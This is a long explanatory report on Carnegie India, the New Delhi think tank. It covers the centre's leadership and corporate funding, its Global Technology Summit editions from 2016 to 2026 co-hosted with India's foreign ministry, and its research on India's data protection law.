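# Carnegie India: Technology Policy, AI Governance and the Global Technology Summit

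## Founding, leadership and funding, 2016 to 2026

Carnegie India is a policy research centre in New Delhi that studies technology, political economy and security. It opened in April 2016 as the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Its main event is the Global Technology Summit, an annual conference on technology and geopolitics that it now hosts with India's Ministry of External Affairs. Its researchers also write on how India should govern artificial intelligence. Neither the Endowment nor the centre takes institutional positions on public policy, so the opinions in a Carnegie India paper are those of the people who signed it.

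### Why New Delhi

The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded the Endowment in 1910. In 1993 it opened a centre in Moscow because it believed that a think tank with global concerns needs a permanent presence abroad, and it later set out to become the first multinational think tank. By November 2011 its plans included India. That month, according to domain-b's *Carnegie Endowment plans South Asia Centre in Delhi* (2011), a delegation from the Endowment called on India's finance minister. Jessica Mathews, then the Endowment's president, spoke of India's "vital geo-political importance" and of encouragement from senior Indian officials. The delegation included Sunil Bharti Mittal, head of the Bharti business group and a trustee of the Endowment, who was still on the board when the Indian centre opened.

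Carnegie India was formally announced on 12 January 2016. The Carnegie Endowment's *Announcing the Launch of Carnegie India* (2016) describes it as the Endowment's sixth international centre, after Beijing, Beirut, Brussels, Moscow and the Washington headquarters. Devex's *India's newest think tank chief talks global leadership* notes that it was the first new centre since Beijing in 2010. The Endowment's own release is dated 5 April, and domain-b's *Carnegie trust opens centre in India* (2016) reported the launch the next day.

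That release, the Carnegie Endowment's *Launch of Carnegie India* (2016), is the best record of what people expected of the centre. William J. Burns, then the Endowment's president, wanted it to help people elsewhere understand Indian perspectives and to bring a global perspective into Indian debates. Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Burns, the trustees and the staff. He welcomed the centre as a reflection of India's democratic traditions, and hoped that it would encourage research among young Indians and strengthen India's partnership with the United States and other countries. Launch statements are usually polite, but this public welcome from the head of government makes the centre's later partnership with the foreign ministry less surprising.

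The Endowment gave the centre three subjects to study: the politics and economics of Indian reform, the country's foreign and security policy, and the role of technology and innovation in changing India and its foreign relations. Indian experts were to lead and staff the centre, with an emphasis on young scholars. Each subject now has its own programme. Political Economy covers economic regulation, public institutions, finance and land. Security Studies covers China, India's borders and the Indo-Pacific. The third programme, Technology and Society, is the most relevant to AI.

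### Three directors

C. Raja Mohan, the founding director, was an established Indian foreign-policy commentator. He had been diplomatic editor of the *Hindu*, wrote a column for the *Indian Express*, and had served on the National Security Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the Indian government. Shivnath Thukral, the managing director, had run corporate branding and strategy at Essar, an Indian conglomerate, after fifteen years at the broadcaster NDTV. He had left Carnegie India by December 2017, when its summit programme listed him as chairing a session as Facebook's director of public policy for India and South Asia (Carnegie India 2017).

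On 3 July 2018 the Endowment named Rudra Chaudhuri as Mohan's successor. Mohan moved to Singapore to direct the Institute of South Asian Studies and kept a nonresident post with Carnegie. Chaudhuri was a senior lecturer at King's College London and had written a history of relations between India and the United States. He also directed an academy at King's that trained diplomats for the British foreign office, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rudra Chaudhuri Named Next Director of Carnegie India* (2018). His later research included the use of emerging technology in diplomacy and statecraft, and technology became the centre's largest programme by headcount during his seven years as director. He still held the post in December 2025, when Lokmat Times' *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* reported his views on AI and chip exports. He has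 since left, according to his Carnegie Endowment biography, *Rudra Chaudhuri*, which gives no reason or date.

On 3 February 2026, the Endowment announced that Anit Mukherjee would become Carnegie India's third director in July. Arun K. Singh, a former Indian ambassador to the United States and France, was to take "a leadership role" in the meantime. By late August 2026, Carnegie India's website listed Mukherjee as director.

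Mukherjee is a former Indian army officer and, like Chaudhuri, came from King's College London. The Carnegie Endowment's *Anit Mukherjee Joins Carnegie India as Director* (2026) describes his field as the intersection of Indian foreign policy, defence policy and Indo-Pacific security. His best-known book, *The Absent Dialogue*, is about how relations between politicians, bureaucrats and soldiers in India affect military performance. Soon after his arrival, he returned to the subject in *A Halting Turn* (2026), arguing that existing defence bureaucracies, however well-meaning, are limited in their ability to bring about transformative change.

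All three directors built their reputations in foreign and security policy, and none came from engineering or the technology industry. That fits a centre which treats technology largely as a matter between states. Mukherjee's record might also mean more work on defence, but after five months it is too early to tell. His superiors in Washington seem to want the technology work to continue. Evan Feigenbaum, the Endowment's vice president for studies, welcomed the appointment by saying that the India story is increasingly about exporting ideas and platforms developed there, and he gave digital technology as his example.

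### A change at the top in Washington

The Endowment also changed presidents that year. Its tenth president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, welcomed Mukherjee's appointment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had already announced in January 2026 that he would step down in July and return to Stanford University to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. On 4 August the AI company Anthropic made him its first chief global affairs officer, Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*.

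His successor is Avril Haines, US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) named her its eleventh president in June, effective 28 September, and its *Senior Leadership* now lists her first. She was in charge by November, when the Endowment disclosed that an intruder at its online donation vendor had exposed the details of a small portion of its contacts (DiMolfetta, 2026).

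On 3 December 2026 Cuéllar spoke for Anthropic, which sells AI models, on a panel at Carnegie India's tenth summit, according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026). Five months earlier he had headed the centre's parent organisation. Such moves are common among think tanks, and Thukral's move to Facebook was an earlier case. They don't prove influence in either direction, but readers of the centre's work on AI should know about them.

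### The Technology and Society programme

On a list of experts that Carnegie India published in about late 2024, ten of the 18 people belonged to the technology programme and three to Security Studies. The other five had posts across the centre. As of October 2026, Carnegie India's *Technology and Society* sets out five areas of work:

- Data, which covers privacy, access to data and its movement across borders.
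- Strategic technologies: semiconductors, space, new defence technology, and export controls, which are a government's limits on the sale of sensitive technology abroad.
- Emerging technologies. Here the programme studies biosafety, AI regulation, the military use of AI, and access to compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models.
- Digital public infrastructure: shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and firms build services. India's Unified Payments Interface, which moves money between bank accounts by phone, is an example.
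- Strategic partnerships, chiefly TRUST, the technology initiative that India and the United States launched in February 2025. Work on the trade and technology council between India and the European Union is at an early stage.

The balance among these areas has shifted. In an appeal to donors from about 2022, Carnegie India described a programme about data, encryption, digital currencies and payments, without mentioning chips, export controls or AI. Konark Bhandari, a fellow at the centre, later said in Tata Trusts' *Policy pointers* that it had traditionally worked on data governance and privacy but was now looking more and more at strategic technology.

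Some of the centre's work happens in closed meetings. In 2024, for example, it brought officials, technology executives, start-up founders and academics together in New Delhi to discuss India's approach to compute. A closed, off-the-record meeting between officials and non-officials of two or more countries is called a Track 1.5 dialogue. It sits between Track 1, formal talks between governments, and Track 2, talks among private experts. Officials can try out an idea in such a meeting without committing their government to it, but outsiders have little means of checking what the meeting achieved.

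The team has turned over quickly, and in October 2026 it had eight members. Bhandari is a fellow, Arun K. Singh is now a senior fellow, and Nidhi Singh, who works on data governance and AI, is an associate fellow. Tejas Bharadwaj is a senior research analyst. The three research analysts are Shruti Mittal, who covers semiconductor policy and AI governance; Adarsh Ranjan, who covers AI and technology partnerships; and Charukeshi Bhatt, who covers emerging technology in international security. R. K. Misra, whom Carnegie India credits with driving the programme, is a nonresident scholar in Bengaluru, the hub of India's technology industry.

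An earlier version of Carnegie India's *Technology and Society*, apparently from mid-2024, listed 13 people, of whom only Bhandari, Bharadwaj, Misra and Arun K. Singh remain. The nine no longer listed include Chaudhuri; Amlan Mohanty, a nonresident fellow who worked on AI and platform regulation; and Shruti Sharma and Shatakratu Sahu, who organised the summit at that time. Neither list includes dates or explanations, so the reasons for the changes are unclear. Seven of the 13 were nonresident, including a former official and specialists on space and climate, whereas Misra is the only nonresident today. The programme now depends more on a few full-time researchers, most of them junior.

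Carnegie India's formal ties to the Endowment in Washington are easier to trace than its working ties. The Endowment appoints Carnegie India's director and publishes its work on the Endowment's website. The Endowment's South Asia Program in Washington has listed Carnegie India staff among its own experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *South Asia*. Katherine Charlet, then director of the Endowment's technology and international affairs programme, spoke at Carnegie India's 2017 summit. Under Cuéllar, the Endowment also built up its expertise on AI and opened a Silicon Valley office in Palo Alto.

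### Who pays

Indian and international donors funded the centre's launch and formed a Founders Committee led by Naresh Chandra, a former Indian ambassador to the United States, and Frank Wisner, a former US ambassador to India. The centre collects donations under the name Carnegie Endowment for International Peace India. In a fundraising appeal from about 2022, it offered donors tax relief under section 80G of India's Income Tax Act of 1961, which let them deduct all or part of a gift to an approved charity from their taxable income.

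Donors could give in three ways. Gifts to the permanent endowment supported the centre as a whole and, according to the centre, protected scholars' freedom to choose their topics. Programme support went to a broad field such as technology. Project support paid for work on a particular question, and the centre's examples included data privacy, encryption and central bank digital currencies. By the centre's reasoning, project support leaves scholars the least freedom to choose their topics.

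The technology programme lists 21 supporters. Eleven are the Indian arms of American companies, and they belong to eight corporate groups: Meta (including WhatsApp), Google, Amazon (including AWS), Microsoft (including LinkedIn), Intel, Qualcomm, Salesforce and Walmart. The German software company SAP is also a supporter. The Indian supporters include Tata Trusts, Nilekani Philanthropies, the software company TCS, the payments company BillDesk, the biotechnology entrepreneur Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw with her company Biocon, and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the Unified Payments Interface. Anthropic was not among the supporters in October 2026. The list has hardly changed since mid-2024, when only TCS was missing. The foreign ministry helps to fund the summit.

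Many of these supporters have a direct interest in what the programme studies. Rules on cross-border data affect Google and Meta, chip policy affects Intel and Qualcomm, and the payments corporation operates part of the infrastructure that the centre recommends to other countries. The breadth of the list is some protection, because the supporters do not all want the same things. The centre discloses their names but not the amounts they gave, so readers cannot tell whether one company funds most of the programme or twenty share the cost, or judge how much protection the breadth gives. *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace India*, a profile of the centre by one of its funders, Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, describes the work on digital public infrastructure and a presence in Bengaluru but also gives no grant amount.

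Carnegie India works in the same field as Indian institutions that have no foreign parent. The Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi, where Mohan was a distinguished fellow before he became director, also runs a large annual conference with the foreign ministry, the Raisina Dialogue. The Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru is closer to Carnegie India in subject. Its researchers study semiconductor geopolitics and AI, from data and compute to applications, and publish primers and surveys of AI governance. According to Takshashila's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme*, they are also drafting a "Techno-Strategic Doctrine for India". Carnegie India could not publish a doctrine in its own name because of its rule against institutional positions.

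## The Global Technology Summit, from Bengaluru in 2016 to New Delhi in 2026

Eight months after it opened, Carnegie India held its first Global Technology Summit, a two-day conference in Bengaluru about India's digital economy. The summit has since become a three-day event in New Delhi, where the foreign minister speaks and officials from several countries meet in private.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Theme |
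|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–7 December 2016 | Bengaluru | The Future of India's Digital Economy |
| 2 | From 7 December 2017 | Bengaluru | The Road Ahead: Navigating Technology and Diplomacy |
| 3 | 17–19 December 2018 | Bengaluru | Technology and Society: Getting the Balance Right |
| 4 | 4–6 December 2019 | Bengaluru | The Future of Data |
| 5 | 14–18 December 2020 | Online | Geopolitics of Technology |
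| 6 | 14–16 December 2021 | New Delhi and online | Global Meets Local |
| 7 | 29 November–1 December 2022 | New Delhi and online | Geopolitics of Technology |
| 8 | 4–6 December 2023 | New Delhi | Geopolitics of Technology |
| 9 | 10–12 April 2025 | New Delhi | Sambhavna ("possibilities") |
| 10 | 2–4 December 2026 | New Delhi | Pravaah ("flow") |

### Bengaluru, 2016 to 2019

S. Jaishankar spoke at the first summit as foreign secretary, the most senior official in the foreign ministry. He became foreign minister in 2019 and has addressed at least five editions since. In Carnegie India's *2016 Global Technology Summit* (2016), the centre said it wanted a forum where industry leaders, academics and technologists could deal with each other's concerns without hindering "technological progress or core national interests". The current description, on the main page of Carnegie India's *Global Technology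 Summit*, still mentions technological progress but not national interests. Before the first summit, the centre edited a special issue of the magazine *Seminar*, in which experts wrote about topics that the summit then took up.

The second summit added diplomacy to the theme, but its agenda also covered business (Carnegie India, 2017). On one panel, an official from the Department of Posts and the founders of two online lenders discussed how digital identity checks, digital signatures and the Unified Payments Interface would change financial services. Suresh Prabhu, the commerce minister, sent a video message.

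Rudra Chaudhuri held his first summit as director in December 2018. It began with student workshops on data, AI and biotechnology, which Carnegie India's *2018 Global Technology Summit* (2018) describes as a new feature. A. Gitesh Sarma, a secretary in the foreign ministry, gave the keynote and then debated technology's effect on diplomacy with France's ambassador for digital affairs. The defence magazine FORCE's *Global Technology Summit held with focus on "Technology and Society"* (2018) also records a discussion of AI-based weapons and a "heated debate" about the military's role in cybersecurity.

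The last Bengaluru edition was about data, particularly how countries can let it cross borders while protecting privacy. Carnegie India's *2019 Global Technology Summit* (2019) describes a workshop where start-ups and venture capitalists could explain their trouble balancing innovation with data privacy. A closed-door discussion on the sidelines covered how to make the data economy safer for the next 500 million Indians to come online. The organisers invited Anja Kovacs of the Internet Democracy Project, a civil-society group, to give the group's view, according to the Internet Democracy Project's *Data Designs for the Next Half Billion* (2019).

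### Online, then New Delhi

The fifth summit moved online because of the pandemic and ran for five days. Ministers from Togo, Nigeria, Austria, Australia and Vietnam took part. Jaishankar opened the event and then talked with William J. Burns, the Carnegie Endowment's president. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also appeared, as Carnegie India's *2020 Global Technology Summit* (2020) shows. On the last day Adar Poonawalla, chief executive of the vaccine maker Serum Institute of India, urged the government to protect manufacturers from frivolous complaints about vaccines, according to a sponsored article by BloombergQuint (2020).

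A year later the summit was held partly online and partly in New Delhi. Its most prominent guests were Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, who gave a special address, and his foreign secretary, Liz Truss, who gave a keynote. Carnegie India's *2021 Global Technology Summit* (2021) also lists a panel of science advisers from the four Quad countries (India, the United States, Japan and Australia). Another panel, on taking the Unified Payments Interface abroad, included the governor of Brazil's central bank and the head of WhatsApp in India. BloombergQuint's *Carnegie India's Global Technology Summit Lays Roadmaps For Global Meets Local* (2021), another sponsored text, reported 4,500 registrations.

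By the seventh edition, India was about to take over the G20 presidency. The first day was subtitled "The Road to G20", and India's chief G20 negotiator spoke that day. Foreign guests over the three days included Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, who spoke about the planned trade and technology council with India, and Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's minister of economic security. AI was a small part of the programme. Carnegie India's *2022 Global Technology Summit* (2022) lists one session on AI in healthcare and one panel on responsible AI, whose speakers included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Endowment's president. In March 2023, seven researchers at the centre published action points from the discussions (Sharma, Rai and colleagues, 2023).

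AI took up much more of the eighth summit. The first day introduced AI and digital public infrastructure, and the last covered AI regulation, computing power and military uses, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023). The US embassy's magazine SPAN (2024) reported that Jonathan Finer, the US principal deputy national security adviser, discussed national security and technology with Arun K. Singh of Carnegie India.

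### No summit in 2024

Carnegie India's list of summit reports has no entry for 2024. The ninth summit took place sixteen months after the eighth, and the tenth twenty months after the ninth. The centre still calls the summit annual, but has held it twice in the past three years. Its main page for the summit does not explain the gap.

A smaller event, the Innovation Dialogue, filled both intervals. It is for engineers, start-ups, investors and legal researchers as well as officials, and it deals with the technical side of policy questions. Carnegie India lists one report on it for 2024 and another for 2025. Carnegie India and the foreign ministry co-hosted the second dialogue in New Delhi on 11 December 2025 as an official preliminary to the AI Impact Summit (Lokmat Times, *Carnegie India to host Global Technology Summit an innovation dialogue in Delhi*, 2025). The dialogues may partly make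 up for the summit's move from Bengaluru, which brought it closer to ministries and embassies but took it away from the city where many of India's engineers work.

### How the ninth summit worked

The April 2025 edition was held at the Oberoi hotel in New Delhi. Carnegie India's *Report 2025* (2025) records more than 6,400 registrations, 98 speakers and 2,002 people who attended in person, the most of any edition to that date.

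The figures for online reach are less dependable. The report gives about 1.55 million video views for the news agency ANI alone, but a later paragraph gives 592,043 for ANI, ThePrint and Asianet together. The report also puts total video views at 2.7 million in one place and total viewership at "over 8 million" in another.

Public talks and panels ran for two days. Jaishankar gave the opening address and then answered questions from Chaudhuri. More than 180 people took part in closed-door sessions. Two of these were Track 1.5 dialogues between India and the United States, one on AI infrastructure and the other on ingredients for medicines. Others covered nuclear cooperation, the security of critical infrastructure, AI in farming and plans for the next AI summit. Carnegie India and the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, ran a private forum for senior officials from India, Europe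 and the United States.

Private and public sessions can cover the same ground. In 2022, the draft agenda in Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* (2022) scheduled a closed discussion of cross-border payments for 8 a.m., and a public panel covered the subject later that day. In 2025, participants in the closed nuclear session wanted India to amend its law on liability for nuclear accidents, and Jaishankar acknowledged on stage that the law needed to change. The report does not show whether the session influenced him or whether its participants already knew his view.

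Students attend through the Young Ambassadors programme, which had its third intake in 2025. That year's students came from eight institutions, including technology institutes, a business school and a law university, and could attend both closed and public sessions.

Chaudhuri explained his aims for the summit in ThePrint's *At the Global Technology Summit, realism meets imagination*. He wanted it to produce outcomes and to cover the promise of AI as well as its risks. He also hoped to get Americans and Europeans to discuss the future of technology together, "albeit behind closed doors".

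### The ministry's part

Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) states that the foreign ministry has co-hosted the event since 2016. The centre's earlier pages suggest that the ministry's role changed more gradually. In 2016 the centre described the summit as "supported by" the ministry, and its descriptions of the 2018 and 2019 editions mention no co-host. In 2020 a sponsored article in BloombergQuint called the summit "co-hosted this year by" the ministry. *Global Technology Summit 2022* (2022), a notice from the High Commission of India in Pretoria, says that the centre had held the summit "in collaboration with" the ministry since 2016, a looser description that fits the whole period.

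Funding follows a similar pattern. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Financial Assistance to the Universities/ Institutions for conducting research* lists payments for conferences and studies over five Indian financial years (April to March). The table compares payments for the summit with those for the Observer Research Foundation's Raisina Dialogue.

| Financial year | Global Technology Summit | Raisina Dialogue |
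|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | None listed | Rs 80 lakh |
| 2017–18 | None listed | Rs 99.6 lakh |
| 2018–19 | Rs 60 lakh | Rs 99.2 lakh |
| 2019–20 | Rs 60 lakh | Rs 1 crore |
| 2020–21 | Rs 35 lakh | None listed |

The ministry may have supported the first two summits in kind, by sending speakers and invitations, or from another budget. Rs 60 lakh was then worth about US$85,000, and the ministry gave Raisina roughly two-thirds more. By comparison, its two autonomous research bodies received a combined Rs 27 crore in 2019–20. The payment was smaller in the first year of formal co-hosting, probably because an online event costs less, but it was still the largest conference payment on the list that year and made up about a quarter of the total. The list ends in March 2021, so it covers none of the New Delhi editions.

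The ministry probably contributes most by attracting people. Foreign ministers and senior officials have more reason to come if they expect to see Jaishankar, and Indian missions advertise the event abroad.

In November 2022 the foreign secretary told Parliament's Committee on External Affairs that the ministry's policy planning division had worked since 2014 to create "India-centric conferences", so that people abroad would know, appreciate and accept what India thinks (*India's Policy Planning and Role of Think Tanks*, 2023). He was speaking mostly about Raisina, but added that the ministry also worked with other institutions on conferences in particular fields. The Global Technology Summit fits that description, and officials from the same division spoke at it in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

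### Independence

A think tank that shares its main event with a ministry may hesitate to criticise that ministry. Members of the committee asked how Raisina, an independent think tank's conference, relates to the government. The foreign secretary answered that the ministry works with the Observer Research Foundation because it invites political leaders, and that speakers at Raisina do assess India's foreign policy critically.

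The bluntest description of the government's interest in the technology summit comes from a notice by the Embassy of India in Ljubljana, *Virtual Global Technology Summit 2020* (2020). According to the notice, the event was meant to discuss geopolitics and technology and to "project India's strengths and concerns". This shows how some Indian diplomats understood the event, though the notice is not an agreement between the ministry and the centre.

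Corporate sponsorship raises a similar concern. In 2025 Tata Trusts was the "philanthropy partner", and the eleven "summit partners" were Meta, Salesforce, Google, Microsoft, Tata Consultancy Services, LinkedIn, Mastercard, IBM, SAP, Qualcomm and Amazon. Mastercard and IBM do not appear among the technology programme's regular supporters, so the summit brings in money from companies that otherwise give the programme none. The state government of Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, also supported the 2022 edition in New Delhi, according to Asianet Newsable.

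Companies that fund the summit also speak at it, so they get more from the arrangement than publicity. The 2022 panel on data localisation, or requiring companies to store data inside a country, included a privacy policy director from Meta, and Chaudhuri interviewed Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs. Katherine Charlet spoke in 2017 for the Endowment's technology programme and returned in 2020 and 2021 as a director at Google to speak on panels about data flows. But such panels need companies' expertise, and the Meta and Google speakers shared their panels with a European Commission official who worked on the rules.

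The centre's formal answer is a disclaimer. Chaudhuri's article ended with a note that his views were personal and not the ministry's, and the Endowment's page on the 2023 summit repeats that it takes no institutional positions. These statements protect individual authors but leave open who chooses the topics and speakers, which matters more at a conference. The centre has not published the terms on which it shares that work with the ministry.

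The programmes give mixed evidence. They have included some civil-society critics, such as Kovacs in 2019. The organisers also scheduled Parminder Jeet Singh for a 2020 round table on open digital systems, according to IT for Change's *Open Digital Ecosystems* (2020). The 2022 agenda included a warning that India's public digital platforms might crowd out private initiative, but the four speakers on that panel came from the foreign ministry, a government-backed e-commerce network, a volunteer group that promotes such platforms, and Microsoft. In 2020, 2021 and 2025, Jaishankar's questioners included a current or former director of Carnegie India. None of this amounts to control by the ministry, but the summit is more useful for learning the Indian government's views than for hearing them challenged.

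Press coverage does little to correct for this. ThePrint was a digital partner of the 2025 summit when it published Chaudhuri's article, and BloombergQuint's pieces on the 2020 and 2021 summits were sponsored.

### The tenth summit

According to an official statement on 1 December 2026, the summit would have more than 25 public discussions and ten closed sessions, with over 350 speakers and participants from more than 20 countries. The four themes were AI at scale, strategic technology partnerships, security and geopolitics, and digital governance and society. These figures, reported in IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026), are forecasts. The figure of 350 combines speakers and participants, so it is not directly comparable with the 98 speakers of 2025.

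Jaishankar spoke on 3 December and said the world was in "unstable equilibrium". He argued that governments and a few institutions once controlled the decisive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and rockets. Today's technologies are commercial, widely available and often open-source, so no country can shape the international order as tightly as before. He said there is now "no Alamogordo moment" and "no Sputnik moment", referring to the first nuclear test and the first satellite. He cited the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, as a weaker actor that uses AI to make up for its lack of resources. According to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), he wanted governments to identify the technologies that build national power, and saw a large role for diplomacy in obtaining them. Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*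 (2026) gives the same two remedies in its headline.

His argument applies better to open-source software than to the most advanced AI, which depends on scarce chips and a few companies. A panel the same day, "Digital Sovereignty: Balancing Autonomy and Access", discussed that dependence. Its speakers came from Anthropic, IBM India, the data-centre company Nxtra by Airtel, Mozilla and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank.

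The company speakers agreed that India does not need to build every layer of its technology itself, according to Business Standard. Kishore Balaji of IBM defined sovereignty as control and choice, and thought a fully sovereign system might be neither possible nor necessary. Ashish Arora of Nxtra expected much of India's data-centre growth to serve foreign customers, which would require openness to foreign technology, but he thought defence and banking needed tighter controls. Linda Griffin of Mozilla was more concerned about the danger of depending on one supplier, and told governments to consider the cost of switching. Each position suits the speaker's business, because IBM and Nxtra gain from an open market and Mozilla makes open-source software.

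Cuéllar, who had led the Endowment until July, spoke for Anthropic. He said the debate on AI had to include India, not only the United States and China. He also defended export controls, saying that democratic countries may sometimes have to put up with their drawbacks to keep their lead in AI, because a model that can find flaws in software can help someone exploit them. Many people at the previous summit would have found that hard to accept. In his 2025 article, Chaudhuri had described how much the threat of controls on open-source technology worried Indian engineers and officials, and participants in that year's workshop on AI infrastructure had asked Washington to loosen its limits on chips.

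IANS's *India has done remarkable job in building digital, local capacities* (2026) reports that speakers in another session that day praised India's digital infrastructure and called for developing countries to work together more closely.

Jaishankar also met Cuéllar in Delhi on 3 December to discuss technology collaboration and trusted partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *Jaishankar meets Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar in Delhi; discusses trusted tech partnerships* (2026). Earlier that day, Anthropic had announced that in early 2027 it would open an applied AI lab in India, where a small team of engineers would work with government agencies, research institutions and non-profits (Prokerala, *Discussed immense potential of technology collaborations*, 2026).

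## Research on data, digital infrastructure, chips and partnerships, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 the Indian government asked a committee under a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, to draft a data protection law. The next month India's Supreme Court held in *Puttaswamy*, a case that grew out of challenges to the national biometric identity system, Aadhaar, that the constitution protects a right to privacy, including the privacy of personal information. Carnegie India's first sustained technology research was on the data protection law. It later studied digital public infrastructure, semiconductors and the partnership with the United States.

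### The case against the 2019 bill

Anirudh Burman, who has since left the centre, wrote most of the research on data protection. He belonged to the Political Economy programme and studied regulators and public administration, which explains his interest in whether the Indian state could enforce a data protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was then the obvious model. In *Will a GDPR-Style Data Protection Law Work for India?*, Burman (2019) objected that a similar law would cost India more and that nobody had analysed its economic effects.

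The government introduced its Personal Data Protection Bill in December 2019. Burman criticised it that month in an op-ed and discussed it with the historian Srinath Raghavan on the centre's podcast, Interpreting India, in the episode *Data Protection in India with Anirudh Burman* (2019). He set out his full case the following March in *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?* (2020).

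The bill covered almost every business that handled personal data by automated means, from technology companies to hotels and real estate brokers. Businesses would have to obtain informed consent, collect only the data they needed for a stated purpose, and delete the data afterwards. A new Data Protection Authority would write detailed regulations and enforce them across the economy.

Burman objected mainly to the bill's idea of privacy. Indian courts had mostly protected privacy to prevent other injuries, such as night-time police visits or telephone tapping. *Puttaswamy* made it a right in itself. The bill followed *Puttaswamy*'s reasoning and regulated how businesses collected and used data, whether or not anyone came to harm. Burman wanted a narrower law against specific injuries.

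Burman then argued that stronger consent rules would not work. The Srikrishna committee had concluded that "on the internet today, consent does not work", but had still proposed more consent requirements. He cited a study in which users of a large software company spent a median of six seconds on the licence agreement, and no more than 8 percent read it in full. Another study tracked over 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites and found that about two shoppers in a thousand opened the agreement. He thought more notices would tire people further and might make them careless, because they would assume that the law protected them.

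His main cost figures came from Britain, where the Ministry of Justice had estimated that the GDPR would cost the country a net £2.1 billion over fourteen years. He expected the burden in India to fall on small firms. Only about 4,000 of the country's estimated 63.4 million enterprises were large, and the bill exempted small entities only if they processed data manually.

He also doubted that the new authority could do its job, because it would have to regulate every sector without expert knowledge of any, in a country whose regulators were already weak. It might write many rules and achieve little, or try to prove itself with harsh penalties. The government could also exempt any of its own agencies from the law, so a privacy law might make surveillance easier.

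Burman suggested instead that people should be free to agree to most uses of their data, with a regulator banning contract terms that were too harmful. EU consumer law treats unfair contract terms in a similar way.

Burman's evidence that people ignore consent notices is persuasive, though none of it comes from India. He also wanted to drop limits on collecting and keeping data, but his evidence does not show that these are useless, since they protect people who never read a notice. Under a law based on harm, an injured person would find it hard to trace the injury to a company because, as Burman himself wrote, the uses of large datasets are opaque and often impossible to foresee. The British figure is a forecast for a much richer economy, and he had no comparable estimate for India.

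The bill also required companies to keep some data in India. Burman and Sharma's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* examined the government's reasons, which included easier police access to data, more growth and jobs, and protection from foreign surveillance.

### The 2023 Act

The government withdrew the bill in 2022 and published a much shorter draft that November. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. Two months later, Burman (2023) compared the Act with the earlier bill in *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*.

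| | 2019 bill | 2023 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | An authority that writes regulations, supervises firms and fines them | A board that investigates and fines but writes no regulations |
| Sending data abroad | Limits on "sensitive" and "critical" data | Allowed, unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country |
| Nonpersonal data | Government may demand it from companies | No such power |
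| Right to move one's data to another provider | Yes | No |
| Criminal offences | One | None |
| Largest fine | 4 percent of worldwide turnover or Rs 15 crore, whichever is higher | Rs 250 crore |
| State agencies | Government may exempt any of them | Government may exempt any of them on grounds such as security and public order |

Most of these changes were what Burman had wanted, although consent remained central. He called the law "modest and pragmatic", but thought it was too much so in places. He welcomed the lower costs and expected businesses to try different ways of complying, with good practice emerging from decisions by the board and the courts. He attributed the change of approach to problems with the GDPR in Europe and years of debate in India.

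Burman was much more critical of the state's powers. If a person has agreed to receive one government benefit, the government can use their data for another without fresh consent, and he warned that this could lead it to combine its databases. For five years the government may also exempt any business from any part of the law, and the Act sets no criteria for these exemptions and no limit on how long they last. The government appoints the board's members, only one of whom must be a legal expert.

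### The privacy advocates' reply

Privacy advocates agreed with Burman about the state but not about the shorter law. Burman thought it gave businesses room to experiment, but the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, complained in its consultation response on the 2022 draft that the draft gave up privacy protections for the sake of brevity. Nobody can settle this disagreement until the board has decided some cases. The columnist Devangshu Datta also disputed the economic argument. *Privacy in the digital Wild West* called the arguments against a privacy law spurious and argued that India needed robust rules to grow without breaches of privacy.

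Gayatri Malhotra's *India's new data protection law* set out the foundation's case against the final Act. The Supreme Court had said in 2017 that any measure restricting privacy must be lawful, suitable, necessary and proportionate, with procedural safeguards. Malhotra argued that the blanket exemptions fail this test, and that every draft had left India's surveillance system unreformed. Access Now (2023), an international digital rights group, objected similarly to the rules on using data without consent.

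Malhotra also noted that the Act amended the Right to Information Act, under which citizens can demand government records. Burman's paper does not discuss this amendment. Officials could already withhold some personal information unless the public interest justified its release. The amendment removed that exception, and activists fear that officials will use it to hide records that expose corruption or the denial of benefits.

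The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 submissions, according to its press office, PIB. NewsClick's *DPDP Rules* reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation called the rules an "important institutional milestone" but said that users still lacked a law centred on their rights. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* explains that the rules take effect in three stages. The provisions on the board applied at once. Those on consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. Most duties for businesses apply from May 2027.

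Experts at Carnegie India's 2025 summit expected the rules to have little effect on banks, which already face strict regulation, and a much greater effect on advertising, online shopping and social media. They also thought consent managers might one day let people pool their data and bargain over it collectively.

Enforcement has hardly begun. In May 2026 the ministry in charge invited applications for a chair and four members of the Data Protection Board, but it had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Companies that want to become consent managers must therefore apply to a board with no members, as Rijo (2026) noted in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. Burman had expected the board's early decisions to guide businesses,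 but three years after the Act it had made none.

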